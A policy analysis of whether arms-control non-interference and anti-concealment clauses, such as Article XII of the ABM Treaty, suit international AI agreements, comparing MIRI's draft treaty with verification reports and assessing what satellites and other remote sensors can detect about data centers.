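# Designing Non-Interference and Anti-Concealment Provisions for International AI Agreements

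## What the clauses are and where they came from

Non-interference and anti-concealment clauses are paired promises in arms control treaties that protect each party's ability to check on the others. A non-interference clause forbids a party to jam, blind, damage or otherwise obstruct the systems another party uses to monitor compliance. An anti-concealment clause forbids deliberate measures that hide treaty-relevant activity from those systems. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote both promises into the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, and negotiators included one or both in most of the major nuclear arms agreements of the next four decades. No international agreement yet limits the development of AI, though researchers have published drafts. Anyone who writes one will have to decide whether clauses written for missile silos can also protect the monitoring of data centers.

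These monitoring systems are called national technical means of verification, or NTM. The term covers any system a state operates without the other side's help to check compliance. Photographic satellites are the main example, but radars, listening posts and seismic stations also count. On-site inspection does not, because the inspected state has to let the inspectors in.

Krepon (2010), in *National Blindness & National Technical Means*, identified the ABM Treaty as the first arms control agreement to use the phrase "national technical means" and called it a polite way of saying "spy satellites". He also asked his readers whether anyone knew how the wording had come about, so its exact origin is unclear. The reason for the euphemism is easier to reconstruct. In 1972 the American government did not publicly admit to flying reconnaissance satellites (President Carter first did so in 1978),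 and Soviet diplomats had spent part of the 1960s denouncing them as espionage. A general phrase let both governments protect the satellites without mentioning them, and it could cover new kinds of sensor without an amendment. However, the treaty text did not settle whether a particular sensor counted.

Writers on AI often borrow from nuclear verification without separating its two main branches. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) distinguishes them. The International Atomic Energy Agency looks inside a state to confirm that a civilian nuclear program stays civilian. In arms control, states judge whether each other's behavior fits the limits they have agreed. NTM clauses come from arms control and presuppose a rival watching from outside.

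### Article XII of the ABM Treaty

The ABM Treaty restricted defenses against ballistic missiles. Each side could build two sites, or only one after a 1974 protocol, with at most 100 interceptors and 100 launchers per site, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Launch sites and their large radars stand in the open and take years to build, so each government could check the main limits by satellite, as long as the other did not interfere with its satellites or hide the construction. Article XII required both in three short paragraphs.

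Under Paragraph 1, which covers the monitoring itself, each party "shall use" the NTM at its disposal in a manner consistent with "generally recognized principles of international law". Although this is worded as a duty, in practice it permitted each party to monitor the other, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) summarizes it as an entitlement. That agreed permission was a considerable gain for two governments that had long treated each other's reconnaissance as hostile.

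The non-interference promise in paragraph 2 covers only NTM "operating in accordance with paragraph 1", which limits it to lawful collection. It protects satellites, since no state owns the space they orbit through, but not spy planes that cross a border without permission. The Soviet Union kept the right to shoot such planes down, as it had done to an American U-2 in 1960. The treaty does not list lawful methods or define interference. This vagueness did little harm with satellites, but it would cause more trouble in an AI agreement, because some of the best evidence about what a computer is doing is inside networks, and states disagree about when international law allows anyone to break into them.

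Paragraph 3 forbids "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification" by NTM of compliance with the treaty. A party breaches this anti-concealment promise only if the measure is deliberate, impedes verification, and hides something that bears on a treaty limit. A new roof over a truck depot, for example, is not a breach, even if the other side's analysts object to it.

The next sentence provides that the obligation "shall not require changes in current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices". Shipyards and missile plants do much of their work indoors for reasons unrelated to treaties. Without this usual-practice exemption, either side could have denounced the other's covered halls as violations from the first day. The word "current", read naturally, limits the exemption to the practices of 1972, which would leave a party less free to put up new covers later.

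The American delegation evidently worried about this point. On May 20, 1972, six days before the signing, it made a formal statement about the matching clause in the companion agreement on offensive missiles. In the statement, which the National Academies' *Interim Agreement* reproduces under the heading "Covered Facilities", the delegation stressed the importance of the clause, particularly its application to "fitting out or berthing submarines". The statement was unilateral, so the Soviet side knew how Washington would read the text but was not committed to the same reading.

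### The treaties that carried the clauses

That companion agreement, the SALT I Interim Agreement, repeats Article XII almost word for word in its Article V. (Krepon cites it as Article XV, which is its number in SALT II.) Satellites could check this agreement's limits too. The parties agreed not to start building new fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after July 1, 1972, and they capped launchers on submarines at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union. Article VI referred questions about compliance to the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC), a joint body that the ABM Treaty had created.

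Later negotiators reused the formula, though not always the whole of it.

| Treaty and year of signature | Clause | Promises | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Art. XII | Both | Ended in June 2002, after US withdrawal |
| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | Art. V | Both | Expired in 1977 |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | Art. II | Non-interference only | In force |
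| SALT II, 1979 | Art. XV | Both | Never entered into force |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Art. XII | Both | Ended in August 2019, after US withdrawal |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty, 1990 | Art. XV | Both | Russia withdrew in November 2023; NATO members then suspended it |
| START I, 1991 | Art. IX | Both | Expired in December 2009 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT), 1996 | Art. IV | Non-interference only | Never entered into force |
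| New START, 2010 | Art. X | Both | Expired on February 5, 2026 |

SALT II also came with interpretive texts on concealment, some of which arose from a dispute over encrypted missile test data. The CFE Treaty is the only non-nuclear agreement in the group, and Krepon knew of no other.

Of the nine treaties, only the Threshold Test Ban Treaty is still in operation. It limits underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons and renews every five years unless a party gives six months' notice, which neither the United States nor Russia has publicly done. News reports tend to overlook it. DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, wrote that no nuclear arms control treaty remains in effect between the two powers, which is true only of treaties limiting their arsenals. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty protects NTM only for checking test yields and has no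 anti-concealment promise, so none of the nine treaties now obliges either country to keep its missiles visible to the other's satellites.

New START expired, and nothing has replaced it. Two days afterwards, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. Whether or not the deal existed, the talks did not follow. At the six-month mark, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Russia had offered to keep the key limits, that the United States preferred a better agreement that would include China, and that there was no dialogue between the two. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman was still complaining that negotiations should already have begun. In November, Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting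 in China* (2026) reported that the leaders had reached understandings on nuclear risks, but these fall short of a treaty with verification articles.

Krepon warned of something like this in 2010, when the Senate was debating New START. If the treaty failed, he wrote, the ban on interfering with monitoring satellites would depend on the Threshold Test Ban and two other treaties that Moscow might leave. The Senate approved New START, which postponed the problem by fifteen years. In the meantime, the INF Treaty ended and the CFE Treaty stopped operating, so the ban now has less treaty support than he feared.

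These promises last only as long as the treaty that contains them, because each clause protects only the verification of "this Treaty." The United States gave notice in December 2001 that it was leaving the ABM Treaty, and Article XII ended with its departure six months later (dates from *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*). Relying on another treaty's clauses is risky for the same reason. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 had no verification provisions of its own and relied on those of START I, which lapsed in December 2009 while the Moscow Treaty still had years to run. An AI agreement would need its own clauses, and they would need to last as long as the limits they serve.

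This is more pressing because China was never a party to the American-Soviet and American-Russian treaties or to the CFE Treaty, and it has signed the CTBT but not ratified it. American and Russian diplomats have spent half a century drafting this language and arguing over it. Chinese diplomats do not share that history, so a phrase that Washington regards as settled may have to be explained and negotiated from the beginning.

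### What an AI agreement would have to watch

AI chips are processors that carry out many simple calculations in parallel, and developers connect thousands of them in a data center to train a large model. Training improves the model's output by adjusting its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used in training, counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation on numbers with decimals. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP. The Nvidia H100, a chip that analysts often use as a yardstick, can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak. At 40% of that peak, 10,000 of them would perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second and reach 10^25 in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.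 Half as many chips would take about 58 days at the same efficiency.

An agreement might prohibit training runs above a FLOP threshold, restrict covered chip clusters (groups of connected chips above a set size), or forbid large data centers that a party has not declared. Some of these are much easier for outsiders to see than others. A satellite can photograph a big data center's building, cooling equipment, substation and power lines, much as it could photograph a missile site. An analyst can estimate the number of chips inside from the power supply and cooling, but the estimate depends on assumptions about the type of chip and how full the building is. Training runs are harder still to identify, because the same chips may be training a new model, answering customers' questions or running scientific simulations, and the building looks the same from above in each case. Model weights are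 also easy to hide, since a trillion of them, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes and fit on a pocket-sized drive. Satellite monitoring alone could therefore support a rule about buildings much better than a rule about FLOP.

### Where US-China diplomacy stands

Panda and McKeon argue that the main obstacles to strong nuclear verification have been more political than technical, and they expect the same for AI. The American and Chinese record so far does not contradict this. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The summit nonetheless ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy noted in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026).

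The two governments published different names for the technology. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) quotes the two official versions, which nearly match except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence (SI)" where the Chinese State Council wrote "AI". Yet the White House said that the two leaders had agreed on the American term, according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026). The mismatch is harmless in a press release, but a treaty's limits and monitoring clauses would both depend on the definition.

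It is also unclear how the incident channel will work. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted either side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents with its own models, but public statements left open who would staff the channel and what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Such a channel relies on self-reporting, so the country with the problem decides whether to send a warning.

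The evidence for the military understanding of November 2026 is weaker than the headlines suggest. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi urged both countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it does not mention military decisions. On the day of the meeting, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that the two presidents disagreed on the wider question of international AI governance.

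Neither government has published a verification provision or a promise about NTM for the incident channel or the military understanding. A promise about NTM would probably add little to either, because satellites cannot show whether an officer or a program chose a target, and an incident channel carries only what the sender decides to report. The Article XII promises become useful once states agree to limit something that takes up space and draws power, and the United States and China have not yet agreed to any such limit on AI.

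## Deciding whether to protect unilateral monitoring

An AI agreement could leave out unilateral monitoring. The parties would still watch each other, as Washington and Moscow did before 1972, but without promising to leave each other's satellites alone or stay visible to them. Researchers who write about AI agreements have approached this choice in different ways. One draft treaty copies the Article XII promises almost word for word. Several technical reports on verification treat unilateral monitoring as something states already do and concentrate on how much it could find.

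### The MIRI draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, argues that governments should halt work toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to make it safe. Its draft treaty has two versions. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents the other version as a research paper.

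Both versions would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and put runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP under international supervision. Smaller runs would stay unrestricted. The ceiling is low, at about a quarter of the 4 × 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues estimate it took to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Parties would also have to move every chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities, where inspectors could check what the chips are doing. Other articles provide for tracking new chips from the factory onward, restrict research that would make training more efficient, and protect whistleblowers. As a last resort, parties could sabotage or bomb a project that was heading for superintelligence.

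The website version puts an International Superintelligence Agency in charge, under a 15-member council that decides most matters by majority vote. In the paper version, the council starts with two members, the United States and China, and either can block a decision.

The promises about national technical means (NTM) are in Article X of both *If Anyone Builds It* and the paper. The table compares them with the ABM Treaty.

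| Provision | ABM Treaty, Art. XII | Website version, Art. X | Paper version, Art. X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of NTM | Each party "shall use" it | Each party "shall use" it | Each party "uses" it |
| Non-interference | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anti-concealment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exemption for existing practices | Yes | No | No |
| Definition of NTM | None | List of methods in Art. II | List of methods in Art. II |
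| Monitoring of non-parties | Not mentioned | Parties encouraged to cooperate | Parties encouraged to cooperate |
| Separate US and Chinese verification efforts | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes |

The most consequential omission is the usual-practice exemption, because data centers do all their computing indoors. Without it, a party accused over a roof or a screen around its cooling plant would have to argue about whether the measure was "deliberate" and whether it impeded verification. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues quote the ABM Treaty's language on using NTM and on non-interference, but not the exemption. They may have judged that an agreement meant to prevent human extinction should allow less concealment than one about missile defenses, or they may have overlooked the exemption.

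MIRI also kept the ABM Treaty's wording, which phrases the permission to monitor as a duty. Scher and colleagues explain in their notes that they intend no such duty, because every party would already have strong reasons to look for a superintelligence project. Drafters of a new text could avoid the problem by writing that each party "may use" its NTM. Article II also adds a list of methods, including cyber capabilities, which raise separate legal problems.

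Both versions add two provisions that have no counterpart in 1972. They encourage but do not require parties to help detect dangerous AI work in countries that have not joined, and to support each other's NTM aimed at those countries. The agreement does not bind those countries, so they can hide data centers or jam satellites without breaching it.

The other addition, found only in the paper, is that the United States and China would each run an independent verification effort built on their existing intelligence services. The agreement's technical body would have to pass them everything it receives, unfiltered. Scher and colleagues believe that both governments will insist on judging the evidence for themselves, and that two separate judgments make the system more reliable. The paragraph does not oblige either government to share intelligence in return.

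Article V of the website version contains a second rule on concealment, which bars parties from splitting up, concealing or reassigning chips to avoid bringing them into declared facilities. This rule is broader than the anti-concealment clause of Article X because it does not mention NTM, so it would apply even to chips in a basement that no satellite could have seen. A party would need some other source, such as an informant or a purchase record, to discover such a breach.

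### Unilateral monitoring in the verification reports

Scher and colleagues concede that NTM would not detect every dangerous violation. The technical literature supports this and shows more precisely where unilateral monitoring helps.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification for AI projects that use thousands of chips for months. Three layers are hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power draw. The other three depend on people, through whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and national intelligence activities. Baker and colleagues think intelligence agencies could help with every verification task, from checking a declared training run to finding a hidden data center, possibly without the other side's cooperation,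 but they say it is unclear how effective this would be.

Baker and colleagues place satellite images outside the six layers, among 15 supplementary mechanisms that they consider either too limited to complete any verification task or too easy to evade. Satellites can still make detection more likely, even if they never photograph the site, because hiding from them can involve more people who might inform on the project. Baker and colleagues observe that a state that builds a data center underwater may have to hire one of the few companies with experience of such work, and that a state that buries or disguises the building will probably pay more and let more people into the secret.

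Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, arrive at a similar ranking. They recommend tracking AI chips from the factory, since fewer than 20 plants fabricate the advanced ones. They advise against relying on a search for secret data centers, which they think may help but is unlikely to be enough for verification unless the agreement covers only very large sites, such as those with more than 50,000 AI chips. However, they estimate that states could start using satellites for this search in less than a year, whereas many of the more precise methods still need years of development.

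A state that leaves a data center out of its declaration risks discovery by foreign satellites and intelligence services. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) considers this check essential, but finds unilateral verification "of limited use" for rules about what computers do, because no state has reliable access to the details of a rival's computations. Harack and colleagues note that cyber attacks and intelligence operations can reveal important facts but probably cannot provide a continuous view of everything that runs in a rival's data centers.

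*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, sorts the options differently. Its abstract names three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and has no separate category for unilateral monitoring.

Unlike these reports, MIRI's draft proposes legal protection for unilateral monitoring. Baker and colleagues refer to national intelligence activities as the status quo, and Scher and Thiergart list satellites and signals collection among intelligence agencies' existing tools. Harack and colleagues define unilateral verification as verification that typically presumes no formal or tacit agreement to make it easier. An Article XII clause does not fit this definition well, because each state does its own monitoring but the monitored state must cooperate by not impeding it. The reports' estimates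 of what satellites can find apply most directly to a state that is free to hide. A state that respected an anti-concealment clause would be easier to monitor, although nobody has measured by how much.

### The case for the clauses

States will monitor each other whether or not an agreement mentions it. This weakens the objection that clauses protecting this monitoring would start a spying contest, but it also raises the question of what the clauses would add.

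These provisions mainly help by making it a breach in itself to blind a satellite or hide from it. Suppose a host dazzles a satellite's camera with a laser whenever the satellite passes over a certain valley. Without a non-interference clause, the watching state would have to argue that the laser is evidence of a prohibited cluster it cannot see. The clause would let it complain about the laser itself, using the satellite operator's evidence, before it knew what was in the valley. No arms control treaty now in force gives this protection to a satellite photographing a data center.

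An early complaint is more useful for AI than it was for missiles. If inspectors discover a silo late, its owner can still destroy it under supervision, but a trained model can be copied to a thousand drives by the time anyone objects. Large data centers take many months to build, so a complaint about a breach during construction could give other states time to act before the chips are used for anything the agreement prohibits.

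The clauses would also make an agreement less dependent on inspectors. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which favors eventual inspections of the largest data centers, notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control for years and that the agreements of the early 1970s relied on NTM instead. It also notes that American pharmaceutical companies lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because they feared for their trade secrets. AI companies could object for the same reason, since their secrets are at least as valuable and much easier to copy.

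Even a state that accepts inspection in principle may refuse it in a particular case. Under the paper version of MIRI's draft, the United States or China could veto a challenge inspection of its own territory but not the other's satellite monitoring. An international agency would also be a poor substitute for national intelligence services. Baker and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national agencies, and that giving an international body the authority to spy would expose every member to a new risk.

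Finally, the clauses could take effect immediately. Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that states could not yet verify rules about computations in data centers, but could do so after five years of serious effort. An agreement signed before that work is finished would have to rely on inspectors, informants and what the parties can observe themselves.

### The case against them

A government that signs the clauses publicly accepts that its rival may monitor its computing industry. Two nuclear powers could tolerate this when counting each other's missiles, because the missiles belonged to the state and had a single purpose. But most large data centers belong to companies, and the same building may hold a new AI model, hospital records and an intelligence agency's work. A broad definition of NTM would let a foreign intelligence service cite the treaty to justify collection that its government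 now has to deny. The requirement that NTM comply with international law limits this harm only where states agree on what that law allows.

Drafters can answer much of this objection by protecting only named methods and stating that the agreement does not make any other collection lawful. A government that objects to the principle of protecting unilateral monitoring would be harder to satisfy. The Soviet Union accepted such clauses once it had its own reconnaissance satellites, but China is not party to any treaty in force that contains them, so American negotiators cannot assume that China would give up nothing by accepting them.

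Another worry is that the clauses would make the agreement look more verifiable than it is. If satellites cannot detect what chips are computing, a ban on hiding from satellites does little to verify a limit on training. Legislators who see verification language taken from treaties that worked may believe that the FLOP limit can be verified as well as the old limits on launchers were. Negotiators might also feel less pressure to settle the difficult question of inspections.

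The benefits would be unequal too. The clauses bind every party equally, but only a state with good satellites and enough analysts gains much from the other side's promise. Baker and colleagues suggest that a country with weak intelligence services could trust the United States to watch China, and China to watch the United States. This might work for a country that worries about one of those two, but it wouldn't help one that worries about both acting together, or about a neighbor that neither has any interest in accusing. The paper version of MIRI's draft would widen the gap by giving the two largest powers an explicit right to all the technical body's information.

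The inequality is less obvious between the United States and China, because both have large fleets of reconnaissance satellites. They differ more in how much their companies and local authorities publish. American developers announce data centers in press releases and argue over power lines at public hearings, so the United States would give up less secrecy by promising not to conceal. Chinese officials may well see the anti-concealment clause as a bigger concession for them than the non-interference clause.

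### When verification reveals too much

This choice is directly affected by a problem that the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use to explain why arms control is rare (summarized in Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). A state will not limit its own weapons unless it can see enough to be confident that its rival is doing the same. But the access that provides this confidence may also reveal the state's own weaknesses, which the rival could exploit in a later crisis or war.

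An agreement is possible only if the side doing the checking can be satisfied with no more transparency than the other side can allow without endangering itself. Two states can therefore fail to agree even if both want the limit and intend to keep it. According to Daley's summary, this problem is worst when unilateral monitoring is insufficient and inspectors have to enter places where permitted and prohibited work go on side by side.

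Daley, a professor and the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, illustrates the two extremes with a comparison from Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Missile silos are large and immobile, and few other structures look like them, so a satellite can supply most of V by itself. A fermenter may be producing beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector trying to find out which will also see much of a company's legitimate business.

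AI computing has features of both. The cluster is a conspicuous industrial plant, but its activity is as ambiguous as a fermenter's. Daley writes that a monitor checking a limit on training might want to know how many chips a site has, how they connect, how busy they are and what they are running. The answers could also reveal how fast a country can mobilize its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work, and how a leading laboratory organizes its research.

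Daley himself argues that these difficulties worsen each other. He imagines an agreement that requires the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance and let a joint body monitor them. If one side restricts access to its records because it fears what the other could infer from them, the other becomes less certain that the first is complying. Better analysis, probably by AI, may recover some of that certainty, but it also extracts more secrets from each record, including old stored ones. The monitored side therefore has to assume the worst about what any record it releases could reveal. Opponents of the agreement in the other country can cite the remaining doubt to demand more access, which revives the original fear. Daley concludes that technically stronger monitoring can make agreement harder.

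Daley proposes a remedy he calls filterability. The monitoring equipment should be able to separate information about compliance from everything else, and the host should be able to check what the equipment collected, kept and passed on. Daley admits that nobody knows whether this is possible against a hostile state. He also notes that such safeguards cannot limit what national intelligence services infer from other sources.

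That last point is a serious problem for combining NTM clauses with carefully filtered inspections. Even if a joint body releases only the statement that a cluster stayed within its limit last month, an intelligence service can combine this with satellite images, power data, job advertisements and shipping records to work out things the filter was supposed to hide. The more the agreement protects unilateral collection, the more material intelligence services have to combine with inspection results, and a cautious host may respond by sharing less with inspectors.

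MIRI's draft would increase the fear because it lets a party attack AI hardware if that party has credible evidence that the owner is pursuing superintelligence in violation of the agreement. A party's military would recognize that a promise to keep its clusters visible helps others build a list of targets. The ABM Treaty had no comparable provision on force, so drafters who include a right to use force should expect more resistance to the anti-concealment clause than its history suggests.

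Daley illustrates his argument with historical examples but has not shown that the loop operates in practice. Harack and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from the Cold War. They credit new ways of verifying missiles with widening the range of possible agreements and eventually making the INF Treaty possible. The two views are compatible if the effect of better monitoring depends on what is being monitored. The INF Treaty eliminated whole classes of missile, so an inspector who found one had found a violation and did not need to learn how well it worked. A training limit permits most of what a cluster does and prohibits a small part of it, which puts it closer to Daley's case.

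The decision depends on how much the clauses themselves would reveal. Satellites and intelligence services already collect whatever they can, so a clause adds only the information that the host would otherwise have hidden. The non-interference clause would add almost nothing unless the host plans to jam or blind satellites in peacetime. The anti-concealment clause has a real drawback, because it takes away covers and disguises that a state might want for reasons unrelated to the agreement.

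Drafters can therefore decide on the two promises separately, as the negotiators of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty and the CTBT did when they included only non-interference. A drafter who meets strong resistance to the anti-concealment promise should still keep the non-interference promise, which burdens an honest party very little and keeps the satellites working.

### Which obligations the clauses help to verify

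A practical way to judge the clauses is to compare, for each obligation in an agreement, what a party could learn about its rival's compliance if the rival respected the clauses with what it could learn if the rival were free to hide. The result differs for the existence of a site, the size of a cluster and the content of a training run.

Protected monitoring is most useful for checking compliance with a duty to declare large data centers. Scher and Thiergart put the power demand of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, which requires substations, cooling plant and long construction. They cite an estimate that only about 500 data centers worldwide had a capacity above 10 megawatts in 2023. The number has grown since, but intelligence services can still keep track of that many. To hide a site of this size, a host would have to bury it, disguise it or power it in some unusual way, and the anti-concealment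 clause would prohibit at least some of those measures.

The benefit of protecting NTM shrinks quickly as clusters get smaller. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s need only about 6 megawatts, roughly the consumption of 5,500 American homes, and they believe that a state could hide a cluster of this size. The state might not even need to take concealment measures. Putting the chips in an ordinary warehouse or an existing data center is not such a measure, so the clause would not forbid it. The smallest cluster that MIRI's draft would regulate, just above 16 H100s, draws about 20 kilowatts at the same power per chip, or as much as some 19 homes. NTM is uninformative about clusters this small, whether or not an agreement protects it.

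Cluster size is an intermediate case. A host that respects the clauses will not mask the heat and power consumption that analysts use to estimate the number of chips, so another party could check the host's declaration against them. If a host reports 20,000 H100s, its site should need about 26 megawatts, and a reading of 130 megawatts would need explaining. But power use alone would not establish how much AI computing the site can do, because many data centers do no AI work and newer chips do more with the same electricity. Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement in performance per watt of about 1.6 times a year, a rate at which the same power supply could support about four times as much computing after three years. NTM can show that a declaration is suspicious, but identifying the chips still requires an on-site inspection.

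The clauses barely affect whether states can monitor the content of training. A run just above the 10^24 FLOP ceiling in MIRI's draft would take 1,000 H100s about 29 days at 40% of their peak speed. The chips would draw about 1.3 megawatts and could be in a declared data center whose owner had concealed nothing. Satellites would not detect the run, even without jamming or deception. Checking compliance with the ceiling requires access to the chips or their traffic, or an informant.

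Nuclear testing offers a precedent for agreements that contain an obligation of this last kind. In early 1963, as Daley recounts, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete test ban and the United States asked for seven, partly because seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. They did not agree, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty prohibited only larger underground explosions, which are easier to detect from a distance, and it did not enter into force until 1990, after the two governments had added on-site measurements. An AI agreement without inspectors could similarly limit the number and power supply of large data centers instead of FLOP. Its NTM clauses would then protect monitoring that can detect violations, but the agreement would not limit smaller clusters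 or what happens inside the permitted data centers.

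## Choosing which kinds of remote collection to protect

A non-interference clause protects only the collection that counts as national technical means (NTM), a term the ABM Treaty left undefined. The Space Review describes how American analysts combined satellite photographs with telemetry (the performance data a missile radios to the ground during a test flight) and signals that ground stations picked up around the world.

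For AI, the most useful distinction is whether the collector has to enter the other state's territory. States have long tolerated observation from outside, while collection from inside requires either the host's consent or a breach of its law. The table applies this test to the main candidates, and its last column suggests how a drafter might treat each.

| Method | What it could show about an AI site | Enters the territory? | Covered by earlier treaties? | Suggested treatment |
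|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical satellites | Construction, substations, cooling equipment | No | Yes, the main case | Protect |
| Thermal satellites | Whether a finished building is running | No | Yes, though not by name | Protect |
| Radar satellites | Construction at night and under cloud | No | Yes, though not by name | Protect |
| Aircraft outside national airspace | Close detail of sites near a coast or border | No | Probably; China disputes some flights | Protect beyond a stated distance |
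| Signals interception from outside | Communications about a site, little about its computing | No | Yes, for missile telemetry | Protect, but exclude cable taps |
| Sensors for underground construction | Vibration and noise from machinery | Usually, because they must be close | Only distant seismic stations | Leave to inspection rules |
| Power-grid and trade data | Electricity use, chip purchases | No sensor does, but the records are inside | No | Separate reporting duty |
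| Purchased commercial imagery | Much the same as optical satellites | No | Unclear | Protect by name |

### What satellites can show

Optical satellites have the best public record. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares company announcements with commercial images. Khazna, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, announced on April 21, 2025 that the steel structures of its Ajman data center were complete. But an image from April 3 showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was still nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Images taken before the roof is added can also reveal how many rows of racks the builders plan, so jamming a satellite during construction would hide more than jamming it later.

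Once a data center's roof is on, analysts rely mainly on the cooling equipment outside. The research group Epoch AI counts fans and cooling units to estimate power use. The true cooling capacity may be half or double what its model estimates, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. A site that the model puts at 100 megawatts might therefore use 50 to 200 megawatts, enough for 38,000 to 154,000 H100s at the 1.3 kilowatts per chip that Scher and Thiergart assume.

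Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centers down to about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s on their slightly lower estimate of power per chip. A site of that size needs cooling towers or large chiller plants that look out of place on a small building. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. At a tenth of the power, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's. An automatic classifier they cite recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. They caution that the limit rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

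The Federation is more doubtful about finding unknown sites, because even a very large data hall can look like any other big building. The two assessments are compatible if it is easier to recognize a data center in a given picture than to search a whole country for one. Protected satellites would then be most useful for checking declared sites and following up tips.

Thermal satellites could show whether a finished data hall is running, which an ordinary photograph often cannot. HotSat-2, which the company SatVu launched on March 30, 2026, can distinguish details about 3.5 meters across. The Federation expects this to be enough to detect heat from roofs, chillers and substations, but has not tested it. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that thermal sensors are unlikely to detect a submerged data center unless it operates in very shallow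 or calm water.

Radar satellites send out microwave pulses and record the echoes, so they work at night and through the clouds that block optical cameras. They would help in rainy regions, where months of construction can pass between clear pictures. But the Federation leaves radar imaging of data centers to future research, so radar's value for AI sites is less certain than photography's.

### Aircraft, signals and ground sensors

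Aircraft can photograph a site from the side and in much finer detail than a satellite can. At xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, an aerial survey in spring 2025 revealed 35 gas turbines where the company had been offered permits for 15. That flight involved no foreign state, whereas a Chinese plane would have to stay outside American airspace, which ends 12 nautical miles from the coast. From an altitude of 12 kilometers, the horizon is about 390 kilometers away, and Memphis is more than 500 kilometers from the Gulf of Mexico, so the plane could not see the site. The United States did use aircraft in international airspace to watch Soviet missile tests, but most large AI sites are too far inland for this.

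Signals interception would reveal less about AI than it did about missiles. A missile under test has to radio its data to the ground, where outsiders can record it, but the chips in a training cluster exchange results over cables inside the building. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the cluster's outside traffic, such as data downloads, is modest and intermittent, and that an owner can eliminate it by disconnecting the training network. Interception may still pick up managers or officials discussing a hidden project. A host will object that the same equipment also picks up conversations unrelated to AI, so the clause should protect the equipment from interference without endorsing everything it collects.

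Geophysical sensors can detect noise, electromagnetic emissions and the vibration of cooling compressors, including from underground sites. In the test ban treaties, NTM included seismic stations thousands of kilometers away, but a compressor's vibration is far weaker than a nuclear explosion's. Koopmanschap and Barten regard these sensors as a way to confirm a suspicion about a known site, since someone has to install them nearby. The same difficulty arises at sea. The study of underwater data centers finds that the value of acoustic detection depends on the inspection rights in the agreement. Drafters should therefore use the inspection article to allow such sensors with the host's consent, and keep them out of the definition of NTM.

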